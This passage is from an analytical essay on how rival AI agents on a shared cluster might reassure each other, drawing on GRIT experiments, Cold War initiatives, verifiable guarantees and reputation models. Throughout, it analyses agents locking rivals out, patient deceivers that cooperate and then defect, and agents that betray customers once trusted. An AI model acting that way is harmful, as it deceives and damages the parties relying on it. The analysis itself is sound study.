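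The fourth obstacle is succession. AI systems already help develop new ones, so a trustworthy system might help build an untrustworthy successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve and could be dangerous if it worked. Developers may need to change a system's goals to correct a mistake, and the rule would, by design, make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

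These obstacles are much more serious for guarantees about a model than for limits on a particular tool. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987 and which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the constraint or build replacements without it, and such weapons would have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal. The shield must also be hard to fool, because its owner might fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

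Patell and Guest expect geographical limits to be easier to agree on and harder to deceive, because the weapon only has to determine its location, not judge who started the fight. They add that even an incomplete guarantee could change a rival's calculations if it made a first strike likely to fail and defence likely to succeed.

On the cluster, an active shield might be an emergency credential that lets A's agent suspend B's jobs only after the operator confirms that B has attacked. The geographical version would be a credential that works only on the machines that A rents. A's agent could use it to restore its own jobs after a lockout, but not to shut B's agent out. This partly answers the objection that a purely defensive party can't recover what it loses. B's agent would still need to verify that firm A holds no other credential and that A's model can't break the limits on this one.

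## Laboratory experiments with people

A verified guarantee would protect B's agent whatever A's agent wanted. Osgood hoped that a series of conciliatory steps would do more, by calming an opponent enough that it wanted to respond. From the 1970s, psychologists tested whether people respond to GRIT in this way. Most of their subjects were students, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose strategy the experimenters had fixed in advance.

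### Thirty rounds against a programmed partner

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, led much of this work. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies, which were presented as another person's choices. The GRIT program sent a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices, and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. A competitive program used its announcements to deceive. A third program played tit-for-tat without messages, and a fourth cooperated half the time.

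GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other strategies, from groups as well as from individuals. The result for groups is useful because firms and governments are groups, and groups can be harder to win over. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) found that teams of three defected somewhat more often than individuals, and were more inclined to defect when they expected the other side to cooperate.

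In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end. So within about ten rounds, players came to treat a partner that had lied to them much like one that had kept its word. This is encouraging for a party with a bad record that wants to make peace, but less so for anyone who hopes that a good record will set honest parties apart.

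In Lindskold (1979), *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, 96 people played against a program that cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and all of the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or switched to GRIT, with messages and some retaliation. The players chose before the program, after it, or at the same time. A player who chooses second can see that the program has cooperated and exploit it without risk, while a player who chooses first has to trust the program. An agent that follows Osgood's rules is normally the one exposed to such exploitation.

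The control program in that experiment neither sent messages nor became friendlier, so comparing it with GRIT tests GRIT as a whole, not any one part of it. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, used more demanding comparisons. They first classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. The program cooperated at a 50% rate for ten rounds, then played GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation for ten more. Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, and it did so from competitors as well as cooperators.

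This partly answers the objection that GRIT is no use against a hostile opponent. But a student who plays a laboratory game competitively may just like winning, and is not necessarily an expansionist. It is also unclear whether the competitors cooperated because they came to trust the program, or because they noticed that it retaliated and decided that exploiting it was not worth the trouble. If they were only deterred, their cooperation would be no better evidence of their preferences than an expansionist's good behaviour under a bond.

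### Exploiting the pacifist

Older experiments tested partners that never retaliated. Players often exploited these partners, both in Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, and in a 1967 experiment by Morton Deutsch's group at Columbia University's Teachers College.

In one of Deutsch's games, each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and lost 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 and the other player lost 20. Over 30 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, a player who cares only about points does best by always defecting, which earns 600, compared with 300 for always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat with a cooperative opening, the same player does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which earns 310, while always defecting loses 270.

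Each of Deutsch's subjects played four series of 30 rounds, one each against an opponent that always cooperated, one that played tit-for-tat, one that always defected, and a real person. Subjects cooperated most with tit-for-tat in every version of the game but one. In several versions, they cooperated less with the opponent that always cooperated than with the real person, who might well defect.

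The exception had the same payoffs as the other two-person versions but presented them differently. Players read that cooperating would earn them 10 and leave the other person's score unchanged, while defecting would earn them 20 and lower the other person's score by 30. In another version, cooperating lowered the player's own score by 10 and raised the other person's by 20, while defecting earned nothing and lowered the other person's score by 10. The totals are identical once both players' choices are added up, yet constant cooperation worked especially well in the first version and poorly in the second. People seem to have been more reluctant to exploit a pacifist when the display made the harm obvious. An AI agent that only maximised its payoff would treat the two versions alike and exploit the pacifist in both.

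Deutsch also asked players what they expected the other person to do. Those who expected defection cooperated 22% of the time, and those who expected cooperation did so 51% of the time. This is only a correlation, since cooperative people may expect others to resemble them. But it suggests a limit on what reassurance can achieve in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who expected cooperation still tried to exploit it about half the time.

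The 1967 experiment used a richer game, in which players could help, cooperate, look after themselves, defend or attack. A partner following the strategy Deutsch called Turn the Other Cheek responded to attacks by rewarding the attacker. A Nonpunitive partner protected itself when attacked but did not attack back, and otherwise returned whatever the player did. A Deterrent partner threatened players who failed to cooperate and counter-attacked when they attacked. Two further partners, the Reformed Sinners, behaved aggressively for 15 rounds and disarmed abruptly on the sixteenth. One then switched to Turn the Other Cheek, and the other to the Nonpunitive strategy.

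Deutsch's group repeated the experiment, partly because the first results had matched their expectations so well that they suspected they had influenced the players. They automated the procedure and nearly eliminated their contact with subjects. In a second report under the same title, Deutsch (1967) says that the results were generally very similar, but that turning the other cheek after an aggressive start was rather less effective than before. The earlier favourable finding about sudden, total disarmament therefore did not hold up well, which fits Osgood's rule against large, sudden opening moves.

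*The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution* (Reychler, 1979) tested eight variables that together accounted for more than half of the variation in how opponents behaved toward a pacifist. Players were less violent and exploitative when they felt close to the pacifist, when they knew its intentions, when they had to justify their behaviour afterwards, and when a non-neutral third party was present.

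Three of these conditions have rough equivalents on the cluster. A's agent can announce what it is doing, firm B can make its own agent explain itself, and the operator can back whichever side keeps the rules. However, Reychler's two strongest predictors were the player's image of the pacifist and demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess how an experimenter wants them to behave. Some of the restraint in these experiments may have been politeness towards the experimenter, which would offer no protection outside the laboratory.

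### Retaliation, announcements or both

Unlike pacifism, a GRIT program retaliates and announces what it will do. Either difference could explain its better results.

A little retaliation goes a long way in terms of payoffs. Suppose a partner normally cooperates. Each time a player exploits it, it defects in the next round with probability *r* and then returns to cooperation. With Deutsch's payoffs, a player who always defects gains 20 in each round in which the partner cooperates and loses 10 in each round in which it retaliates. There are *r* rounds of retaliation for every round of exploitation, so the player's average is

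(20 − 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

Steady cooperation pays 10 a round, which is at least as good as exploitation once *r* reaches one half. The partner can therefore let every second offence go and still make exploitation unprofitable. The expansionist's payoffs from the first section give the same threshold, because 1.5 / (1 + *r*) falls to 1 when *r* is one half. This works for things the agents on the cluster do repeatedly, such as taking turns in the queue. It doesn't deter a lock-out, after which there may be no next round in which to retaliate, and it assumes the player cares about later rounds.

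An earlier experiment suggests that the retaliation has to continue during the conciliatory strategy. In Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, 60 women began by threatening a programmed opponent with a 10-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When they imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from them in return. It then began sending honest promises to cooperate. At first, the women who had lost 10 points responded better to the promises than those who had lost 5 or 20. The difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when a player exploited a promise.

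Promises from the opponent that had never retaliated were not significantly less successful than promises from the one that had matched the penalty. An agent may therefore not need to prove its toughness before conciliating. The evidence is thin, though. If the women were split evenly, each condition had only 15, and an experiment that small can easily miss a real difference.

The best test of GRIT's announcements is Betz (1991), *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*. Forty men and forty women played a prisoner's dilemma described as an arms race, with six levels of choice instead of two. Their simulated opponent followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated or stayed silent. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication also made players less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

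However, players exploited GRIT more often than they exploited tit-for-tat. Whether the extra cooperation is worth the extra exploitation depends on how the payoffs for each compare with those for mutual defection. With Deutsch's payoffs, a player gains 20 from mutual cooperation and loses 10 by being exploited, so one additional round of cooperation makes up for two of exploitation. With the cluster's payoffs, it takes two additional rounds of cooperation to make up for one of exploitation. An agent with the cluster's payoffs could therefore reasonably prefer tit-for-tat on the same evidence that would lead Deutsch's players to choose GRIT.

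Betz suggested that GRIT might need modifying to avoid exploitation. One such modification, combining it with tit-for-tat, brought no advantage over standard GRIT in a later six-choice game with 120 players. A 1986 experiment in Lindskold's programme separated the elements of GRIT's communication and found only a weak effect.

Retaliation and announcements probably both matter. Retaliation removes the profit from exploiting a conciliatory partner. Announcements help the other player interpret a cooperative move, as Osgood expected. They are also a little better than cheap talk because the next move shows whether each one was true. In 1978, the program that made false announcements did worse than GRIT.

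Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. The laboratory and interstate studies both favoured a policy of general reciprocity, with unilateral initiatives to break out of periods in which both sides keep competing. Unilateral steps have a smaller role in this policy than Osgood gave them, because they only restart cooperation, which reciprocity then maintains.

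### Letting players choose the risk

In Lindskold's experiments the experimenter set the amount at stake, although Osgood's strategy depends on the parties raising it themselves. Deutsch had tried giving players that power in the 1960s, by letting them multiply either their own payoffs or the other person's by any number from 1 to 10. The experimenters thought players would use the multiplier to commit themselves gradually and so build trust. Players did cooperate slightly more, and chose larger multipliers, when each could see the other's choice. But Deutsch concluded that they were not skilled enough to build trust with it.

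A later design had much better results, with cooperation reaching about 95% in some of the studies. In 2005 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues introduced a prisoner's dilemma with variable dependence, in which players choose how much to entrust to their partner as well as whether to cooperate. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma combines these decisions, so a player afraid of losing can protect herself only by defecting, which looks hostile. In the new game she can cooperate while entrusting very little, and entrust more as things go well.

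This is good evidence that people can do what the models of starting small recommend. It supports separating the two decisions on the cluster too, so that B's agent can reduce its exposure to A's agent without appearing to attack it. A player waiting to defect at a larger stake would also have cooperated for most of the game, so a cooperation rate of 95% does not show that 95% of the players were trustworthy.

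Some recent experiments tested whether taking a risk together creates trust. *Rewards of Risky Interdependence in Same- and Cross-Race Interactions* (Knox, 2025) reports five of them, with 1,001 participants in total. In the first three, pairs of Canadian undergraduates who had never met did tasks designed to bring them closer, then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half played a risky version, in which they saw each other's choices and were paid for one round. The other half played a safe version, in which choices were secret and no money was involved.

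The risky game produced more cooperation. It also raised trust about twice as much as it raised liking, whether or not the players were of the same race. Players who had played it entered a later negotiation less worried that their partner would exploit them. In the last two experiments, people who only imagined going through the same procedure underestimated how much trust the risky game would build.

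The result fits signalling theory, because a partner learns more from cooperation when defection would have paid. But the two versions differed in what players could see as well as in the money at stake. Players who never saw their partner's choices could not learn from them, so the safe game would probably have built less trust even with the same sums.

Knox's explanation gives another reason to doubt that the finding transfers to AI agents. On this account, people cooperate in these games largely because they feel they ought to and would feel guilty otherwise. Their partners overlook this social pressure and conclude that the person is unusually trustworthy. Some of the new trust is therefore mistaken, though the mistake is harmless as long as most people feel the same pressure. An AI agent may not feel it, so if B's agent learned to judge counterparts from records of human games, it could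 trust A's agent more than the evidence justified.

### Honest programs and small sums

In these experiments, a program offered the reassurance, and nearly all the programs were sincere. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to honest conciliation, not how well they detect dishonest conciliation. The competitive program of 1978 did lie, but it made its false announcements in the first 20 rounds, when players could catch them, and then cooperated to the end. A mimic would cooperate first and defect later. A proper test would have a program follow GRIT faithfully for 20 rounds, let the stakes grow, and then defect, while other players met a program that stayed honest. If players entrusted the same amount to both programs just before the defection, GRIT would have given them no protection against a patient deceiver.

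Any deceivers in these experiments were the subjects themselves, who had little to win and, with only about half an hour to play, little reason to be patient. It is also unclear which way the small sums bias the results. In another of Deutsch's studies, people who played 20 rounds for real dollars cooperated 6.3 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for imaginary dollars. (One of the report's tables swaps these two columns.) This suggests that people look more cooperative than they are when they play for points. Yet in a study that Deutsch ran with colleagues in several countries, bargainers cooperated more for money than for points, and Knox's pairs also cooperated more when money was involved. Knox's pairs had begun to like each other, which may be why money did not make them competitive. The stakes in all these experiments were far lower than in a lock-out or a war.

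The results also depend on who plays. In Deutsch's first strategies experiment, the experimenters had to discard many subjects who cooperated so readily that they never encountered the strategy being tested. The remaining students were more combative, but the number discarded suggests that much of the population was friendly to begin with. GRIT may look safer in such a population than it would among rivals with a history of conflict.

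For AI agents, the part of this evidence that depends on payoffs should carry over best. Exploiting a partner that retaliates often enough is unprofitable for an agent that chooses its moves by their consequences, whether or not it has feelings. Only tests on the agents themselves can settle whether they respond to announcements as suspicious people do, or share people's reluctance to hurt a pacifist. Researchers have begun to run language models through comparable games. Unlike Lindskold, they can play the same agent thousands of times against both an honest partner and a patient deceiver, and compare how the agent behaves before the deceiver betrays it.

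## The historical record of unilateral initiatives

The players in Lindskold's experiments had little to lose. During the Cold War, governments made similar conciliatory moves with armies and nuclear weapons at stake, and historians can often check how officials on the other side interpreted them. Those officials usually saw several possible motives besides peaceful intent.

### Khrushchev's unreturned troop cuts

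Between 1953 and 1961, the Soviet Union cut its armed forces by more than two million men without a treaty. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, report that the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. The administration held that the Soviet economy had forced the cuts and that they mattered little in the nuclear age.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses archives to study how American officials interpreted nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. By January 1960, the officials understood the Soviet troop cuts fairly well. The latest cut would leave the Soviet Union with 2.42 million troops, fewer than the 2.5 million that Eisenhower's disarmament adviser had just recommended as a minimum for the United States. Officials saw that Khrushchev was defying his own military, but they offered nothing in return because the cut did not affect the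 Soviet missiles that now worried them most. An expansionist state that relied on missiles could have done without the troops.

Khrushchev also weakened the message of his troop cuts by boasting about his missiles and pressing the West to leave Berlin. When Kennedy responded to that pressure in 1961 by calling up reserves and seeking more missiles, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before. The United States had neither exploited the smaller Soviet army nor rewarded Khrushchev for shrinking it.

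Even a government that passes a test set by its rival may not be believed. In April 1953, Eisenhower named a Soviet withdrawal from Austria as one of the acts that would show good faith. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw in May 1955, but Bowen finds that American officials treated the agreement as a manoeuvre that Moscow could easily reverse. Bunn and Holloway, however, credit Soviet gestures after Stalin's death with reducing distrust enough to make the 1955 Geneva summit possible. Both accounts could be right, since a government can agree to meet a rival it doesn't believe.

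### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy called for a relaxation of tensions in a speech at American University. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) reports that the Soviet government turned off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and within a month and a half negotiators had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests.

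The exchange slowed that autumn. Etzioni, the sociologist who proposed gradualism, analysed it in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), which Clinton St. Quarterly quotes at length. He concluded that the initiatives had worked so well that they made the administration uncomfortable. Public hopes for further measures were high, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun making its own offers, so Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood.

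The exchange continued after the stall. In his Belfer Center article, Matthew Bunn points out that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson. Bunn and Holloway list a freeze on military budgets, cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and the withdrawal of some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. This cooperation ended after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965.

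It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's 1962 book. Bidgood found two entries for the book in Kennedy's papers, but one describes a copy that a man in Ann Arbor had sent in, which doesn't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The halt to testing was also conditional, which makes it closer to Schelling's version of reciprocal restraint than to Osgood's.

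The United States gave up little by halting atmospheric tests, because it could still test underground and could resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union did. An expansionist government could have made the same offer, so it was weak evidence of American motives. The Soviet Union also did not exploit the halt.

Both leaders may already have wanted what the initiative achieved. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the test ban to the shock of the missile crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to lower tension and raise Soviet living standards. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. On this reading, the initiative helped two governments coordinate on the restraint they already preferred, much as talk helps players in a stag hunt.

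### Gorbachev's moratorium and troop cuts

In July 1985, a few months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States did not match it, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. A government can make such a pause less of a sacrifice by testing more beforehand. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that many hurried tests preceded the 1958 moratorium.

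Gorbachev also continued a Soviet moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons and asked the United States to join it. The Reagan administration instead tested such a weapon in 1985. Continuing the moratorium still worked, because Congress could respond even though the administration had refused. In 1986 Congress cut off funds for further tests against objects in space for a year, provided that the Soviet Union continued its moratorium, and it renewed the restriction in various forms until 1995.

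The troop cuts were a far larger step. On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever happened in negotiations. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Bunn and Holloway note that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe went beyond anything NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks. A senior CIA analyst told the Senate that anyone who had predicted such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy.

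The new Bush administration was still wary. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev was probably using a "peace offensive" to make trouble within NATO. In September, a presidential directive called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that Moscow could reverse only at great cost. By October, American intelligence had confirmed that the withdrawals were proceeding as promised.

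NATO had already responded in part. In May 1989, it offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It later gave up a planned short-range nuclear missile, and in July 1990 it declared that nuclear weapons would be a last resort. A treaty on conventional forces followed in November 1990. By then the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and Germany had reunified.

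The cuts would have deprived an expansionist state of much of its means for a surprise attack on Western Europe. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the cuts, if carried out, would end the threat of a sudden conventional attack. But an expansionist state willing to wait might still have accepted them. Intelligence analysts warned in 1989 that the Soviet Union could still attack after longer preparation, and that it might be saving money to modernise its forces.

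Bowen argues that officials judge reassurance largely by whether the leader offering it puts his own position at risk. Gorbachev did so by pursuing unilateral cuts that much of the Soviet leadership opposed. He won the leadership's consent by describing his plan in outline and leaving out the numbers. American officials recognised the risk he was taking and concluded that he was sincere. However, the same risk made his promises look less durable, because they feared he had gone too far and that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his policies.

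The political scientist William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck by how many signals the Soviet Union had to send before American doubts eased. This is less surprising if each signal was weak evidence. Suppose officials initially saw an 80% chance that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and that a security-seeking state was one and a half times as likely as an expansionist one to make each gesture. It would take seven independent gestures to bring that probability below 20%. If a security-seeking state were four times as likely to make each one, two would bring it down to 20%. But Gorbachev's gestures were not independent. If economic weakness could explain one military cut, it could explain the next, so further cuts did little to rule it out.

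Whether the West exploited Gorbachev depends on what counts as exploitation. NATO did not attack, and the Soviet Union kept its nuclear deterrent. But Collins (1999), in *Reply*, finds evidence that the Reagan administration meant to accept Soviet concessions without reciprocating and credited them to its own toughness. Soviet officers complained that NATO would not discuss naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many Soviet conservatives considered the process a disaster, and some of them supported the attempted coup of August 1991. Osgood's safeguards guard against attack, so they would not have prevented the loss of Eastern Europe, where popular movements ended Communist rule and Gorbachev chose not to stop them by force.

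Bunn and Holloway describe Gorbachev's policy as a persistent GRIT strategy. Collins examined this interpretation in detail in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), and allowed in a later reply that the strategy was "perhaps unconscious". Scholars also disagree about how much the strategy explains. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) emphasise the material pressures on the Soviet Union. In *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), Jason Ralph grants that GRIT played a role but objects that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. In *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri (2002) gives weight to both leaders and economic and social change, and expects scholars to keep debating how much each mattered.

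### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

After the coup failed, the Soviet Union began to break up, and American officials worried about who would control the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad and remove non-strategic nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. He also took long-range bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make his own moves depend on its response.

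Gorbachev replied eight days later with steps that went further. He promised to withdraw Soviet non-strategic weapons, by one estimate more than 10,000 of them, to central bases. He also took bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Russia continued the reductions after the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Matthew Bunn calls them the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever.

Bush's move risked little. The United States kept the missiles on its submarines and a few hundred bombs in Europe, and it could have sent the withdrawn weapons back if Moscow had not responded. An expansionist government with such a large remaining arsenal could have done the same. Moscow also had an obvious reason besides trust to reciprocate, because both governments wanted the Soviet weapons under central control, and Moscow had already begun to remove them from the outlying republics.

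There is no sign that either side exploited the other, but neither could be certain. The announcements did not provide for verification, and by 1998 the two governments had still not agreed on a comprehensive way to count the weapons they had dismantled. Bunn and Holloway cite reports that each was dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, and they warn that weak verification could make later initiatives harder to defend politically.

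### Reciprocity in the statistics

People tend to remember episodes in which something happened. Statistical studies can reduce this bias by also covering uneventful years. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) used records of events to measure cooperation and hostility among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They applied vector autoregression, which predicts each government's behaviour from its own recent behaviour and that of the others. The others' behaviour improves the prediction if a government reciprocates, but not if it only follows routine.

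Goldstein and Freeman found that all three governments reciprocated, and that relations improved overall despite repeated partial setbacks. Their follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), describes their behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. This routine helps explain why a single gesture often fails. Bunn and Holloway, drawing on the 1990 book, report that GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat because its user keeps making gestures and asks for a response, whereas one cooperative act was too little to overcome a rival's inertia.

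These results support Osgood's advice to persist, but they show little about motives, because an expansionist that returned small favours while waiting for a larger opportunity would also count as a reciprocator.

Bunn and Holloway's own survey of the Cold War suggests a different conclusion from the statistics. All but one of the reciprocated measures they identify between 1957 and 1972 were conditional, meaning the initiator would act or continue only if the other side did something specific. The exception was the unwritten restraint that protected reconnaissance satellites. They believe secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures after the missile crisis. Conditions also protect leaders from critics at home. Yet Bunn and Holloway judge that Gorbachev's unconditional troop cuts had more important long-term results than any of the other measures.

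These cases don't establish a success rate for unilateral initiatives. Conditional offers failed too. President Carter sought a Soviet concession in exchange for cancelling the neutron bomb, but the two sides could not agree on one. Nobody has a complete list of the offers that governments made privately and then dropped. The successes also cluster in 1963 and around 1990, when the leaders on both sides had other strong reasons to ease tensions. There are too few cases to separate the effect of an initiative from the conditions that made a leader willing to try it.

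### Governments and AI agents

Even when American officials believed Gorbachev, they doubted that his policy would outlast him. AI agents have the same problem, because firm A could replace its agent.

Kennedy's administration was unprepared for Soviet offers that went beyond its own, and an agent could have the same problem if it had permission for only the first step. Before announcing a small step, A's agent should also find out which larger ones firm A would allow.

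Unlike these leaders, an agent has no generals to anger or office to lose, so it mostly can't offer the evidence that Bowen found most persuasive to American officials. Firm A's investors or customers might object to a concession, but the pressure would fall on the firm's managers, and B's agent might never see it.

Much of the governments' hardware was also visible from outside. American intelligence could check the withdrawal of tank divisions, and each side could detect most of the other's nuclear tests. Credentials and copies of a model are more like the small warheads of 1991, which were easy to hide and hard to count. The withdrawals of those warheads succeeded without verification, but both governments had their own reasons to carry them out at the time. Two agents on a cluster cannot assume they share such an interest.

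Troop cuts are also much slower to reverse than changes to an agent's permissions. The test halt of 1963 is a closer parallel, since either government could have resumed atmospheric testing without rebuilding an army. Each could accept the risk that the other would resume because it would probably have detected the first test and could then have resumed its own, with its nuclear forces intact. B's agent, by contrast, might have no chance to respond after a lock-out.

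## What a copyable agent can lose

Unlike Gorbachev, an AI agent has no office to lose. Its misconduct can still deprive its principal of money, business or access, and an agent whose choices follow its principal's interests will try to avoid such losses. But Firm A can reverse many losses by copying its agent, restoring it from a backup or registering it under a new name. If any of these would bring back what the agent lost, the risk of losing it should not reassure B's agent.

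### Effort, computation and time

Wojtowicz and DeDeo attribute the value of a careful apology to what they call the "one person, one brain" principle. Nobody can enlarge their own capacity for thought, so an hour spent on an apology leaves less time for everything else. They cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher (2023), which found that people thought an apology less sincere and were less likely to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI, but that light use, such as correcting the grammar, made no difference.

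Reducing the effort a signal takes weakens it but does not always make it uninformative. Suppose forgiveness is worth 10 units of effort to anyone, and a careful apology takes 4 units for someone who means it and 12 for someone who doesn't. Only the sincere person apologises. If AI reduces both amounts to 1, everyone apologises and the apology carries no information. If AI halves them, to 2 and 6, apologising is still easier for the sincere person, but the insincere person now apologises too, because forgiveness is worth more than 6. The apology then separates the two only when forgiveness is worth between 2 and 6, so it can support less trust than before.

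Unlike a person, who has only one brain, firm A's agent can be copied. While it spends an hour on an apology, firm A can run a second copy to do its other work, so the effort costs firm A only the price of the computation. Copying the agent or restoring a backup doesn't recover that money, but both types pay the same price, so burning computation is a flat cost, like deleting prepaid credits.

A good apology also shows that its writer understands the harm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo compare this to proofs of knowledge in cryptography, in which one party shows that it knows something by doing something it could not do without that knowledge. A's agent could list exactly which of B's jobs its reservation had endangered. However, an agent planning a lock-out would need to know this too.

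Time passes the test slightly better, because a backup can't restore a lost week. But another copy can keep working during that week, so waiting is a loss only if something scarce sits idle, such as the processors firm A is renting, and the rent is the same for both types.

### Deletion and exclusion

Firm A might delete a copy of its agent to show good faith, or promise to delete the agent if it misbehaves. If the firm had a backup, it would lose only what the agent had learned since the backup was made. Restoring an older version could even erase the agent's memory of the misconduct and the punishment.

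Deletion can also be a worse signal than a cost that is the same for every firm. Suppose a replacement would cost firm A 100 to train. A loses 100 if it is security-seeking and deletes every copy, but almost nothing if it is expansionist and secretly keeps one. A reassuring move should instead cost an expansionist firm more than a security-seeking one. To rely on the deletion, firm B would need evidence that no other copy exists, and seeing one copy deleted doesn't provide it.

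A ban from the cluster, similarly, deters misconduct only if the operator checks which firm is behind each new account.

### Cheap pseudonyms

An agent can't copy its reputation to a new name, so if it abandons its old name, it loses the goodwill attached to it but also escapes its bad record. The fear of losing a good name restrains an agent less when its identity is easy to replace. This problem is usually called "cheap pseudonyms," after Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

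Suppose an honest agent earns 10 a month, and one that betrays a customer earns 16 that month but must then change its name. If customers treat newcomers as well as anyone else, an agent can earn 16 every month by betraying a customer and changing its name each time. If customers give newcomers less business, so that a new name earns only 4 a month for its first three months, betrayal brings in 28 over four months and honesty brings in 40. Distrusting newcomers therefore removes the incentive to betray, but every honest newcomer loses 18 over its first three months.

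### When a good reputation is worth betraying

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that, in each period, either works honestly for a fee or takes what customers have entrusted to it and restarts with a poor reputation. The agent's reputation has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Five stars from two customers and five stars from two thousand have the same level but different maturity. Level and maturity together determine demand, the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent.

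Write *v* for demand, as a share of the maximum. On each unit of business, an honest agent earns a fee *f* and a dishonest one can steal *θ*. The agent must also deposit a stake of *s* per unit of business, which it forfeits if it steals. Tying up the stake costs *a* per unit of stake in each period. Restarting costs *k*, and the new name is then worth *V*₀. As before, *d* measures the agent's patience. If reputations change very slowly, betrayal pays when

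(*θ* − *s*)*v* − *k* + *dV*₀ > (*f* − *as*)*v* / (1 − *d*).

The left side is the amount stolen, minus the stake and the cost of restarting, plus the value of the new name. The right side is the honest income the agent would earn by keeping its old name forever. The full model also lets an honest agent spend money on better service to improve its later ratings.

In the baseline that Gatta and colleagues use, the agent can steal 70% of the business entrusted to it, earns a 6% fee, and pays 0.05 to restart with 1% of maximum demand. If *d* is 0.9 and there is no stake, betrayal is more profitable than honesty once demand exceeds about 45% of the maximum. At maximum demand, betrayal is worth 0.66 and honesty is worth 0.60. A 10% stake that costs 3% per period to tie up lowers the value of betrayal to about 0.56 and that of honesty to about 0.57, so honesty is more profitable at every level of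 demand.

That margin is narrow, and in the model a dishonest agent always forfeits its stake. If the agent forfeited it only 80% of the time, as on the cluster, betrayal would again be profitable when demand exceeded about 90% of its maximum.

Without a stake, this agent behaves well while its reputation is modest and betrays its customers once its reputation is excellent. A better reputation raises both the fees it can expect and the amount it can steal. The temptation grows with reputation if *θ*, the gain from theft per unit of business, exceeds *f*/(1 − *d*), the present value of earning the fee on one unit forever. With *d* at 0.9, the theft is worth 0.7 per unit and the fees are worth 0.6. With *d* at 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and betrayal never pays. A more patient agent has more reason to be honest here because the relationship has no known end.

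Gatta and colleagues also find that betrayal is more tempting if the agent can keep its old name, with part of its reputation intact, than if it has to start again under a new one. This is because a new name attracts hardly any business in the model. If new names could win business quickly, *V*₀ would rise and starting again would be a much weaker punishment.

### A public registry in practice

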